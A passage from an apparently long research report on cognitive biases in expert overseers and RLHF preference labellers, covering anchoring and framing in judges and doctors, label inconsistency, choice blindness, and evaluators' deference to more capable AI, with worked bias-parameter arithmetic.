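The large replications of anchoring and framing mostly tested students and volunteers, but companies hire many overseers for their expertise. A developer whose chatbot gives legal or medical advice may pay lawyers or doctors to judge its answers, and must then decide what to do with bias parameters from lay participants. *Biases in legal decision‐making* (Teichman, Zamir and Ritov, 2023) reports that training and experience sometimes make people less susceptible to biases, but often do not. Findings for other professions are at least as mixed, so the evidence does not clearly support shrinking every published bias by the same fraction, perhaps 20%, to account for expertise.

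### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked American magistrate judges how much they would award a plaintiff in a hypothetical civil case. Some of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. The motion had no merit, because the plaintiff's damages were obviously larger. The 50 judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, while the 66 who never saw it awarded $1.25 million, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

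In the simple model of anchoring, where w is the strength of the anchor's pull, the judges had a w of (1,250,000 − 882,000) / (1,250,000 − 75,000), or 0.31. Lay participants had values between 0.25 and 0.52 on general-knowledge questions. The judges therefore seem about as susceptible to anchoring as lay participants, although no lay group decided the same case.

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals a criminal case and a suggested sentence. In one experiment the suggestion came from an irrelevant source, in another the participants knew it was random, and in a third they threw dice to produce it. The suggestion influenced their sentences in all three experiments. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports effect sizes of d = 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80 for these experiments, from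 samples of 42, 39 and 52 people.

A meta-analysis of anchoring covers 29 studies with 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. When one group saw an anchor and another saw none, the average effect size (d) was 0.64 for laypeople and 0.49 for professionals. When one group saw a high anchor and the other a low one, it was 0.94 for laypeople and 0.84 for professionals. The professionals anchored less in both designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the first design, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 to 0.67 for professionals and 0.41 to 0.86 for laypeople, so the data are consistent with professionals anchoring much less than laypeople or just as much.

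The comparison has other weaknesses. Few of the studies tested both groups on the same case, and Bystranowski and colleagues counted law students as professionals. They also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it lowered the overall averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. Similar values of d can also correspond to shifts of different sizes. If the standard deviation of sentences were two months for judges and four for laypeople, a d of 0.84 for judges would be a shift of 1.7 months, and a d of 0.94 for laypeople would be 3.8 months.

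Effect sizes also vary far more between tasks given to professionals than between professionals and laypeople. Among the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues collected, d ranged from 0.03 to 1.75 in experiments with experienced international arbitrators. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that judges awarded more in damages if they knew of a legal maximum. In that experiment, d was 0.46 for 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 for 58 American judges.

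Judges may even respond to numbers that laypeople ignore. In Many Labs 2, a number in a product's name had almost no effect on sales estimates. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists a second failed replication of that effect, from 2020, in which David Shanks and co-authors suggest that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the anchor. But *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) reports that a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges. Perhaps judges attend closely to everything in a case file. Establishing a difference between experts and laypeople would require laypeople to decide the same case, but a developer should not assume that experts ignore irrelevant numbers in an AI's answer.

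In *Insurers, Illusions of Judgment & Litigation*, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2006) gave insurance professionals tests of this kind. They found that insurers were not immune to such illusions, but seemed to make more economically rational decisions than others involved in litigation.

### Doctors and the framing of survival

The classic medical experiment, *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982), asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation treatment. Some participants read how many patients survived each stage, and others read how many died.

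Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery when the figures described survival and 50% when they described deaths. Tversky and Kahneman later noted that the framing effect was no smaller for physicians than for patients. The calculation used for the disease problem gives a default pull η of 0.83 for the physicians, compared with about 0.45 for the typical participant in similar tasks. This difference may come from the task rather than the participants. Still, a developer who used the lay figure reduced by 20% would correct less than half of the physicians' bias.

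The physicians chose as if they were patients, so the experiment does not show how they would advise a real patient. But anchors also affect judgments doctors make in their work. Noel Brewer and co-authors found in 2007 that irrelevant numbers changed doctors' estimates of how likely a patient was to have a disease, just as they changed patients' estimates of the risk of infection.

Reviews of medical decisions confirm that biases are common among doctors but do not show whether doctors are less biased than other people. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) covered 20 studies with 6,810 physicians and linked biases such as overconfidence and anchoring to diagnostic errors in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios. Those percentages describe errors in particular cases, so a developer cannot convert them into a value of w or η.

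### Dealers who lose a bias and traders who have more of it

Some of the best evidence that experience removes a bias concerns the endowment effect. If an experimenter hands out two equally popular goods at random, about half of the recipients should want to swap, but usually far fewer do. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied people in two real marketplaces and found that the effect faded as their trading experience grew. List also tested whether this was only because people without the bias are more likely to become dealers, and concluded that experience itself played a significant role.

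It is less clear what the dealers had learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which good a person prefers from uncertainty about the act of trading, and suspect that the second matters more. If so, dealers have become comfortable with trading and may weigh losses as heavily as before. Their experience also did not protect them from every bias. In an earlier experiment, List found that professional sports card dealers made the "more is less" error, valuing a set of good cards less when it also included a few worse ones.

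In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) expected experience to weaken another bias but found the reverse. Myopic loss aversion is the tendency of loss-averse people to avoid a good risk if they look at its results too often. The researchers recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and could bet any part of them. A bet had a 1/3 chance of gaining two and a half times its size and a 2/3 chance of being lost. Some participants bet and saw the result each round, while others fixed their bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

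Some arithmetic shows why this should matter. If value is proportional to money, a single bet of one unit is worth

(1/3) × 2.5 − (2/3) × λ,

which is positive if the loss-aversion coefficient λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the participant loses three units with a probability of 8/27 and otherwise comes out ahead by 0.5, 4 or 7.5. The three bets together are attractive if λ is below 1.56. A person with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse the bets one at a time and accept them in threes.

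The students bet an average of 50.9 units when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw combined results. The traders bet about 45 and 75, so combining the results raised their bets by about two and a half times as much as it raised the students'. Most of that difference comes from the bets made with combined results, where the traders bet significantly more than the students. When they saw every result, the traders bet slightly less than the students, which could be chance.

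The traders could have shown the larger effect without having a higher λ. In the calculation above, people with a λ below 1.25 bet under both treatments and people with a λ above 1.56 bet under neither. Only those in between respond to the treatment, and there may have been more of them among the traders. Another experiment with professionals from the same exchange suggests that they were less loss-averse than students. In *Information Cascades*, students behaved as if losses loomed larger than gains, while the professionals behaved the same whether they stood to gain or lose.

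Myopic loss aversion also appears in traders' ordinary work. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform without telling them that it was an experiment. Traders who saw prices every four hours invested 33% more in a risky fund than those who saw them every second, and their profits were 53% higher. The profit figure depends on the fund, which the researchers had designed to rise on average. The study had no lay group, but it showed that the effect persists with real earnings and a familiar task. The effect was about half as large as among the Chicago traders, who had bet roughly 67% more when they saw results less often, so a number measured in a laboratory may be wrong even for the same profession.

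### Estate agents and the asking price

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents and business students tour a house, gave them a listing price that varied between participants, and asked them to estimate the house's value. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman puts the anchoring index (equivalent to w) at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. He adds that the students admitted the price had influenced them while the agents denied it, so a developer cannot rely on experts to report their own anchoring.

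Later results vary widely. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* repeated the comparison of agents and students and found an index of 67% for the agents. But in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) showed appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert and found no statistically significant shift towards it in their own valuations. The difference was in the direction anchoring predicts, so the effect may have been small rather than absent.

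Research on loss aversion in property markets also doesn't support a general reduction in bias estimates for professionals. Earlier work on housing and share trading, including a study of home sellers by David Genesove and Christopher Mayer, suggested that professionals were less loss-averse. *Loss aversion and anchoring in commercial real estate pricing* (2013) found that experienced investors in commercial property were at least as loss-averse as others.

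### Why one expert discount fails in both directions

Four of these comparisons report a number for both groups.

| Task | Laypeople | Professionals | Professionals relative to laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment, anchor or no anchor (d) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Legal judgment, high or low anchor (d) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Value of a house, high or low listing price (w) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
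| Bets, combined results or every result (units) | 11.6 | 30 | 2.6 |

A 20% discount seems reasonable for the first three rows, but for the traders in the last row it would predict an effect of 9.3 units, less than a third of the real one. For List's experienced dealers, a developer using this discount would correct for a bias they no longer have. Suppose a dealer will not sell a card for less than $100, and the developer believes laypeople ask twice what a thing is worth to them. With a 20% discount, the developer assumes the dealer asks 1.8 times what the card is worth to him and infers a value of $56. If the dealer has no endowment effect, the true value is $100.

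The dealers got quick feedback on their decisions, which judges lack. Working inside their own field doesn't set the dealers apart, because judges anchor when they set damages and estate agents anchor when they value houses. A dealer who refuses good trades soon earns less than other dealers. A judge who sets a sentence too high may never find out, because nobody can look up the correct sentence. Insurers are closer to the dealers, because they settle many claims and see what each one costs.

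Frequent feedback can also worsen bias. The result of a single bet is mostly luck, but seeing every loss made the traders more cautious. An overseer who approves an AI agent's actions may therefore do better with a weekly summary of outcomes than with an alert after each failure.

The effect of accountability is harder to assess because most of the experiments with judges used hypothetical cases, without opposing lawyers or the prospect of an appeal. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, asks whether such safeguards, or deciding on behalf of other people, moderate judges' behaviour. Raters also decide on behalf of other people, but their decisions usually can't be appealed. None of the comparisons above varied feedback, familiarity and accountability separately, so this explanation of the pattern remains a plausible guess.

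The comparison suggests that the hired experts who most need testing are those who rarely learn whether their ratings were right. A programmer who rates code can run it and discover her mistake within seconds, but a doctor who rates a chatbot's advice about chest pain will probably never learn what happened to the patient. In this respect, the doctor is more like a judge than a trader.

### Experts who label AI output

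The professionals in these experiments judged court cases, treatments, bets and houses, not answers from an AI. Comparing experts' labels of AI output with laypeople's would provide the missing evidence only if it measured bias as well as accuracy, because the more accurate group can also be the more biased one.

Suppose expert and lay labellers each judge 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer sounds more confident, and that answer is better in exactly half the pairs. The lay labellers pick the better answer in 35 of the 50 pairs where it sounds more confident and in 35 of the 50 where it sounds less confident, so they are 70% accurate and their errors favour neither style. The experts pick it in 48 of the first 50 pairs and 37 of the second, so they are 85% accurate, but 13 of their 15 errors favour the confident answer. In the noisy-choice model with a default pull, η is 0 for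 the lay labellers and about 1.1 for the experts. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hire the experts, perhaps rightly, but would not know that training on their labels would make the chatbot sound more confident. High agreement among the experts would not reveal the problem either, because people who share a bias agree.

A better test would randomly vary the wording of the same answers, for example by giving a survival rate or a death rate, and estimate η separately for experts and laypeople. If the experts' η is 0.36, about 120 independent choices for each wording are enough to detect their bias four times out of five. Finding out whether 0.36 is lower than a lay value of 0.45 takes about 4,000 choices for each wording in each group, because the difference is much smaller than either value. Small differences are hard to detect, which helps to explain why legal experiments with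 thousands of participants have not settled whether professionals anchor less.

### What to assume about a hired expert

Anchoring and framing shift professionals' judgments in the same direction as laypeople's, including in tasks from their own field. This is not true of the endowment effect in experienced dealers, and loss aversion among professionals depends on the task. A developer should expect experts to have a bias unless their work has given them quick, clear feedback on that error.

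The mathematical forms used to model these biases fit professionals about as well as they fit laypeople. A weighted average can describe how judges and estate agents respond to an anchor. The loss-aversion parameter λ does not fully explain the traders' bets, which also depended on how many outcomes they saw at once. An overseer who reviews an AI agent's results one by one may therefore need a different model from one who reviews them in batches.

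For anchoring, the lay average is a better starting point than a discounted one, because the evidence that professionals anchor less is too weak. Legal professionals' average d of 0.84 for high against low anchors is almost the same as the 0.825 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports for anchoring in general (as Hedges' g, a close relative of d). But the arbitrators' results show that a single task can differ greatly from any average. For the endowment effect and myopic loss aversion, the lay average is not a safe starting point.

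These experiments compare groups, so they do not provide a bias parameter for an individual expert. Years of experience cannot substitute for that parameter, because Englich and colleagues found that experience did not reduce anchoring among legal professionals.

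## People who label preference data for AI training

Several research groups have measured the errors people make when they label answers for AI training or do similar tasks. Some of these errors resemble those of laboratory participants, but a developer would not expect the others from the research on gambles, delayed rewards and anchoring.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that a developer has trained on good example answers. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and their choices train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For each label, training reduces −ln logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the log loss of the noisy-choice model with β = 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer half a unit below the rejected one, it gives the rater's label a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the chosen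 answer half a unit ahead, the probability rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. The language model then trains on these scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The method works as intended if each label is a noisy sample of a stable preference, because the noise then cancels out with more labels.

### Labels with no preference behind them

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many respondents gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters also produce non-attitudes, and they place labels on a spectrum by how much each reveals about a rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, and a constructed preference, which the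 rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, reveals a little. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across wordings. Other labels are measurement artifacts, which arise when a rater misreads the answer or the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters contradict themselves by searching two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

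The second figure overstates the errors. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt worse than the other in four of those pairs. For the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

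In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One rater scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts depend on their judgment of whether anybody could have a real preference about the content. For example, they classified every contradiction about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude because they could think of no such preference. The counts also cover only inconsistent labels, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

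Inconsistent raters could change what a model learns about safety. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. However, part of this pattern may come from how consistency is measured. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so a filter for consistency also favours severe raters. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by screening applicants for them.

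In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some pairwise comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. If a rater picks one answer with a fixed probability p each time, and ties and memory play no role, the two labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then implies a p of 80%, or log-odds of about 1.4. When participants had first called an answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is compatible with chance.

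### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

In a choice-blindness experiment, the researcher secretly replaces what a participant chose and sees whether she objects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 online participants who compared chatbot answers. After each choice, participants saw the chosen answer on a new page, with a request to justify it. On four trials per participant, the page displayed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as her selection. She could not see the other answer.

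Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose between explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. In the classic version of the experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants missed 87% of swaps. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of those who stayed silent had noticed it.

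The result suggests that a written justification is a poor check on a label, because people can fluently defend an answer they rejected. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, since participants made their choices before the swap and ordinary labelling sites don't swap answers. Developers also can't estimate β or η from it, because a rater may have had good reasons for her choice and then forgotten which text she preferred.

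To measure how much damage unstable labels could do, Wu also swapped a random share of the labels in a public dataset before training reward models on it. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model took 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped.

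The noisy-choice formula explains why. If raters prefer A to B by 73 to 27 and Wu swaps 16% of their labels, the split becomes about 66 to 34. The log-odds fall from 1 to about 0.65, but A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Random errors therefore shrink score gaps long before they reverse rankings. Errors concentrated on close comparisons do much more damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The retest also found that preferences were least stable on close comparisons.

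In a final test, Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the picks were inevitably no better than random, because such labels contain no information. Yet the damaged model's scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. A developer who watched only those scores would think the chatbot was improving. Replacing raters with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some of the model judges Wu tested also accepted a choice they had not made.

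### Mistaken beliefs about what an action will do

A rater who knows what she wants can still mislead an AI if she is wrong about the consequences of its actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped an elf plan a route past holes to a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move, so participants could not learn what the ground was really like by watching.

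Participants gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to stop and plan again. Shaheen and colleagues scored how closely each person's feedback matched cautious routes suited to slippery ground.

Among people who saw a grassy landscape, the reassuring text lowered the perceived risk of slipping by 1.33 standard deviations. Each standard deviation increase in perceived risk moved feedback 0.45 standard deviations towards caution. The text's estimated effect on feedback through beliefs is the product of the two, −0.59. For people who saw an icy landscape, it was −0.33. The text also had effects of −0.48 and −0.66, respectively, that did not pass through the measured beliefs. This may be because some participants took the text as a hint about what the researchers wanted, or because a single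 five-point question measured beliefs poorly.

The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably would not remove it. The experiment used a simple game and induced extreme beliefs, so it can't show how large such errors are in ordinary labelling.

In the game, a player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. A person who thinks she has a 1/3 chance of slipping on a square beside a hole expects to lose about 33 points there, so she prefers a detour of six extra steps. If an algorithm learns from her feedback using a model in which the ground is stable and she knows it, it will infer that she dislikes the square itself by at least 6 points. An AI with that reward would take the detour even after she had learned that the ground was safe. A rater who marks down a piece of code because she wrongly believes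 it will crash creates the same problem.

### What raters take "better" to mean

When raters compare stretches of an AI agent's behaviour, they may judge what the agent earned or how well it acted. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards it contains. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return. Regret measures how far a segment falls short of ideal behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome and future rewards are not discounted,

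regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that ideal behaviour would earn from that point on.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is four steps away, so V(start) is −4. A segment of two steps towards the goal has a partial return of −2 and a V(end) of −2, so its regret is 0. A segment of two steps away from the goal also has a partial return of −2, but its V(end) is −6, so its regret is 4. A rater who judges by partial return is indifferent between the two segments, while one who judges by regret, with β = 1, picks the first 98% of the time.

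In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared the partial return and regret models with 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had learned the rewards in a delivery van game. The log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, roughly equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model described the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With few labels, the regret model also produced rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often, while with many labels both models produced such rewards.

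People's judgments depend partly on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to conform to each preference model without changing the rewards in the game.

| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the partial return or regret of each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
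| Train raters in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The new questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Most of the groups were small, so the failures are weak evidence that a method doesn't work. In the test with two games, the regret model already fitted untrained raters' choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of raters trained in partial return, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired the raters.

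Raters who fit the assumed model more closely do not necessarily give more useful labels. After people were trained in partial return, their choices matched that model more closely, but the rewards inferred from those choices led to comparatively poor driving. Knox and colleagues had already identified a weakness that could cause this. Raters who judge by partial return give the same labels whether the reward for each step is −1 or +1, because the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length is the same in both cases. Yet with a reward of +1, the best plan is to wander forever instead of heading for the goal.

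A developer can mostly ignore the difference between the two models when raters judge finished chatbot answers. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the models are equivalent when both segments start from the same point and run to the end of the task, and outcomes don't depend on chance. The choice of model matters more for AI agents, because raters may see only part of a long task.

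### A separate β for each kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) keep the noisy-choice model but measure β instead of assuming it. In a calibration phase, they give a person a known reward function and ask for feedback that follows it. They then choose the β that makes the feedback most probable, separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

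They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is better than B by one unit, and an algorithm starts with equal odds on this and the reverse. A rater with a β of 1 picks B 27% of the time. After one such mistake, an algorithm that assumes β = 1 gives the truth a probability of 27%, but one that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1%. If the rater never errs, both algorithms favor the truth, and the one that assumes the lower β is just less confident. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, because that finding assumes unlimited data, whereas their algorithm had only five pieces of feedback and chose from a fixed set of rewards.

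Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To infer each reward function, they used a β fitted to feedback on the other four. They measured the reward lost by acting on the inferred function, not how well it predicted people's choices. A fitted β reduced this loss for demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. Fitting β made no difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Raters of chatbot answers are probably less reliable, judging by the retest after three days, so a fitted β may help more with their comparisons. A fitted β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who were optimistic.

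### Lowering β where a language model suspects bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a different β for every label:

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. The main experiment used a θ of 0.40 and a k of 30, so a label with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. With these settings, the formula comes close to keeping some labels and discarding the rest.

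The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions that tempt people into known errors. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, 29 of which they used. They turned each question into a pair with one correct answer and one biased answer. They then simulated biased raters instead of using human ones, marking the biased answer as better in three labels and the correct answer as better in one.

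A reward model that fits these labels with any fixed β must favour the biased answer. At β = 1, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 units in favour of the biased answer. If the correct label has a β of 0.95 and each of the three biased labels has a β of 0.05, the best-fitting gap is about 2.5 units in favour of the correct answer. The table shows the share of CogBias test questions that language models answered correctly after training with such reward models.

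| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β of 1 | β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% correctly. On BRU, the adjusted model reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with fixed values of β, though the test had only 21 questions.

The gains depend on the language model that estimates D. For the 21 biases where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. Each pair contained exactly one biased answer, so identifying that answer also identified the correct one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the language model's ability to recognise biased answers, not from information in the labels. In ordinary chatbot comparisons,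 both answers may contain a textbook bias, or neither may.

The researchers took the list of biases and the ideas behind the questions from psychology, but none of the numbers. They chose k and θ by testing combinations on validation data with known correct answers, except that they set θ for BRU to the median bias score in the training data. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to correct the language model where it tended to get the direction wrong. They expect the best settings to differ between datasets and groups of raters.

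### Errors outside the classic list

The contradictory harm ratings for reworded prompts resemble ordinary framing effects. Most of the other errors don't correspond to loss aversion, probability weighting, present bias, anchoring or framing. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference to distort, which amounts to a β of 0 for that comparison in the noisy-choice model. Choice blindness affects what a rater remembers and defends, but it doesn't push her labels in any particular direction. A mistaken belief about consequences can push her labels a long way, but correcting for it requires a model of her beliefs rather than a bias parameter.

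Raters may also disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently. Other raters try to influence the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed that their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

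*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress and distressing content may also shift what raters reward, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose rested raters choose a comforting answer 50% of the time and strained raters 70%. If half the labels come from strained raters, the answer wins 60% of comparisons, and hiring more people under the same conditions does not correct this. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes a pilot study. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary answers.

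### What a local calibration set needs

A developer who wants to measure these errors needs a calibration set, a collection of extra labels that shows how her raters err. She should collect them with the same interface, instructions and question as the real job, because changing any of these can change how people judge. Ghafouri and colleagues list several kinds of items that would reveal unstable preferences, and she can draw more from the other experiments.

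| Possible error | What to include |
|---|---|
| No stable preference | The same comparison in a later session |
| Influence of wording | The same content in different words |
| Influence of position | The same two answers in the opposite order |
| Different meanings of "helpful" | Several items for each meaning, and interviews |
| Mistaken beliefs | Questions about what the rater expects to happen |
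| Strain | Records of workload, breaks and earlier content |

Repeated items measure only how consistent raters are. To separate errors from values, the developer also needs comparisons for which she knows the reward. She could tell raters that a user needs his savings within a year and cannot afford a loss, then ask which advice suits him better. This resembles Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase and has the same main weakness, which is that raters may follow an assigned goal more or less reliably than they follow their own judgment. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that giving people a known reward may be difficult in some settings.

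The sample size needed depends on whether the developer wants an average or a value for each rater. If raters repeat their choice about 68% of the time, 300 independent repeats across the group would give that rate to within about five percentage points. With 20 repeats from one rater, the margin is about 20 points, too wide to tell a fairly reliable rater from one who is guessing. Matching the group's precision would take more than 300 repeats from each person. The developer should also set aside some of the known-reward comparisons and check that the fitted model predicts them better than a single β does.

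## People who check the answers of a more capable AI

The raters in the labelling experiments mostly compared answers they could judge for themselves. An evaluator has to decide whether an AI's answer is correct, sometimes on a subject where the AI is more capable than she is, so her opinion of the AI may affect her verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. An evaluator who knows that a model is usually right may look for facts that support its answer, find a few and approve a mistake.

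### How much deference is correct

Deferring to a better-informed source is often sensible, though. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and a model gets 75% of such questions right. An evaluator's own first guess is right 55% of the time, and her errors are independent of the model's. When the two disagree, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the model is right at

(0.75/0.25) × (0.45/0.55) = 2.45,

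a probability of 71%, so she should accept its answer. If her guesses were right 75% of the time, the odds would be even. If they were right 90% of the time, the odds would be 1 to 3, and she should overrule the model. An evaluator who is right 55% of the time and always defers will approve every mistake the model makes, yet with nothing else to go on she can't do better.

Bias is only the deference that goes beyond the evidence. One way to write it is

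log-odds that the model is right = her own evidence + ln(0.75/0.25) + b,

where her own evidence is negative if it points to the other answer, ln(0.75/0.25) is about 1.10, and b is the bias parameter. With b = 1, an evaluator whose guesses are as reliable as the model's would give its answer a 73% chance in a disagreement, when she should give it 50%.

A developer can't estimate b without a benchmark for what the evaluator knew. If the evaluator had good reason to think the model was right 90% of the time, she should have added 2.20 instead of 1.10, and a developer who assumes 75% will mistake the difference for bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds another benchmark, a rational decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice as often as the real person does, but in the cases where it helps most. A person who does worse than this benchmark is deferring in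 the wrong cases.

### A model that is right three times out of four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew only that a model was right most of the time. In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave the probabilities again. When the researchers had asked the model the same questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

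Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% of the time after it, which was still significantly less often than the model alone (75%). The results depended on whether the model's guess was right. The percentages in the last row were calculated from the published totals.

| | Model's guess right | Model's guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 576 | 192 |
| Average shift towards the guess (log-odds) | 1.51 | 0.80 |
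| Participant ended with the right answer | about 82% | 37.5% |

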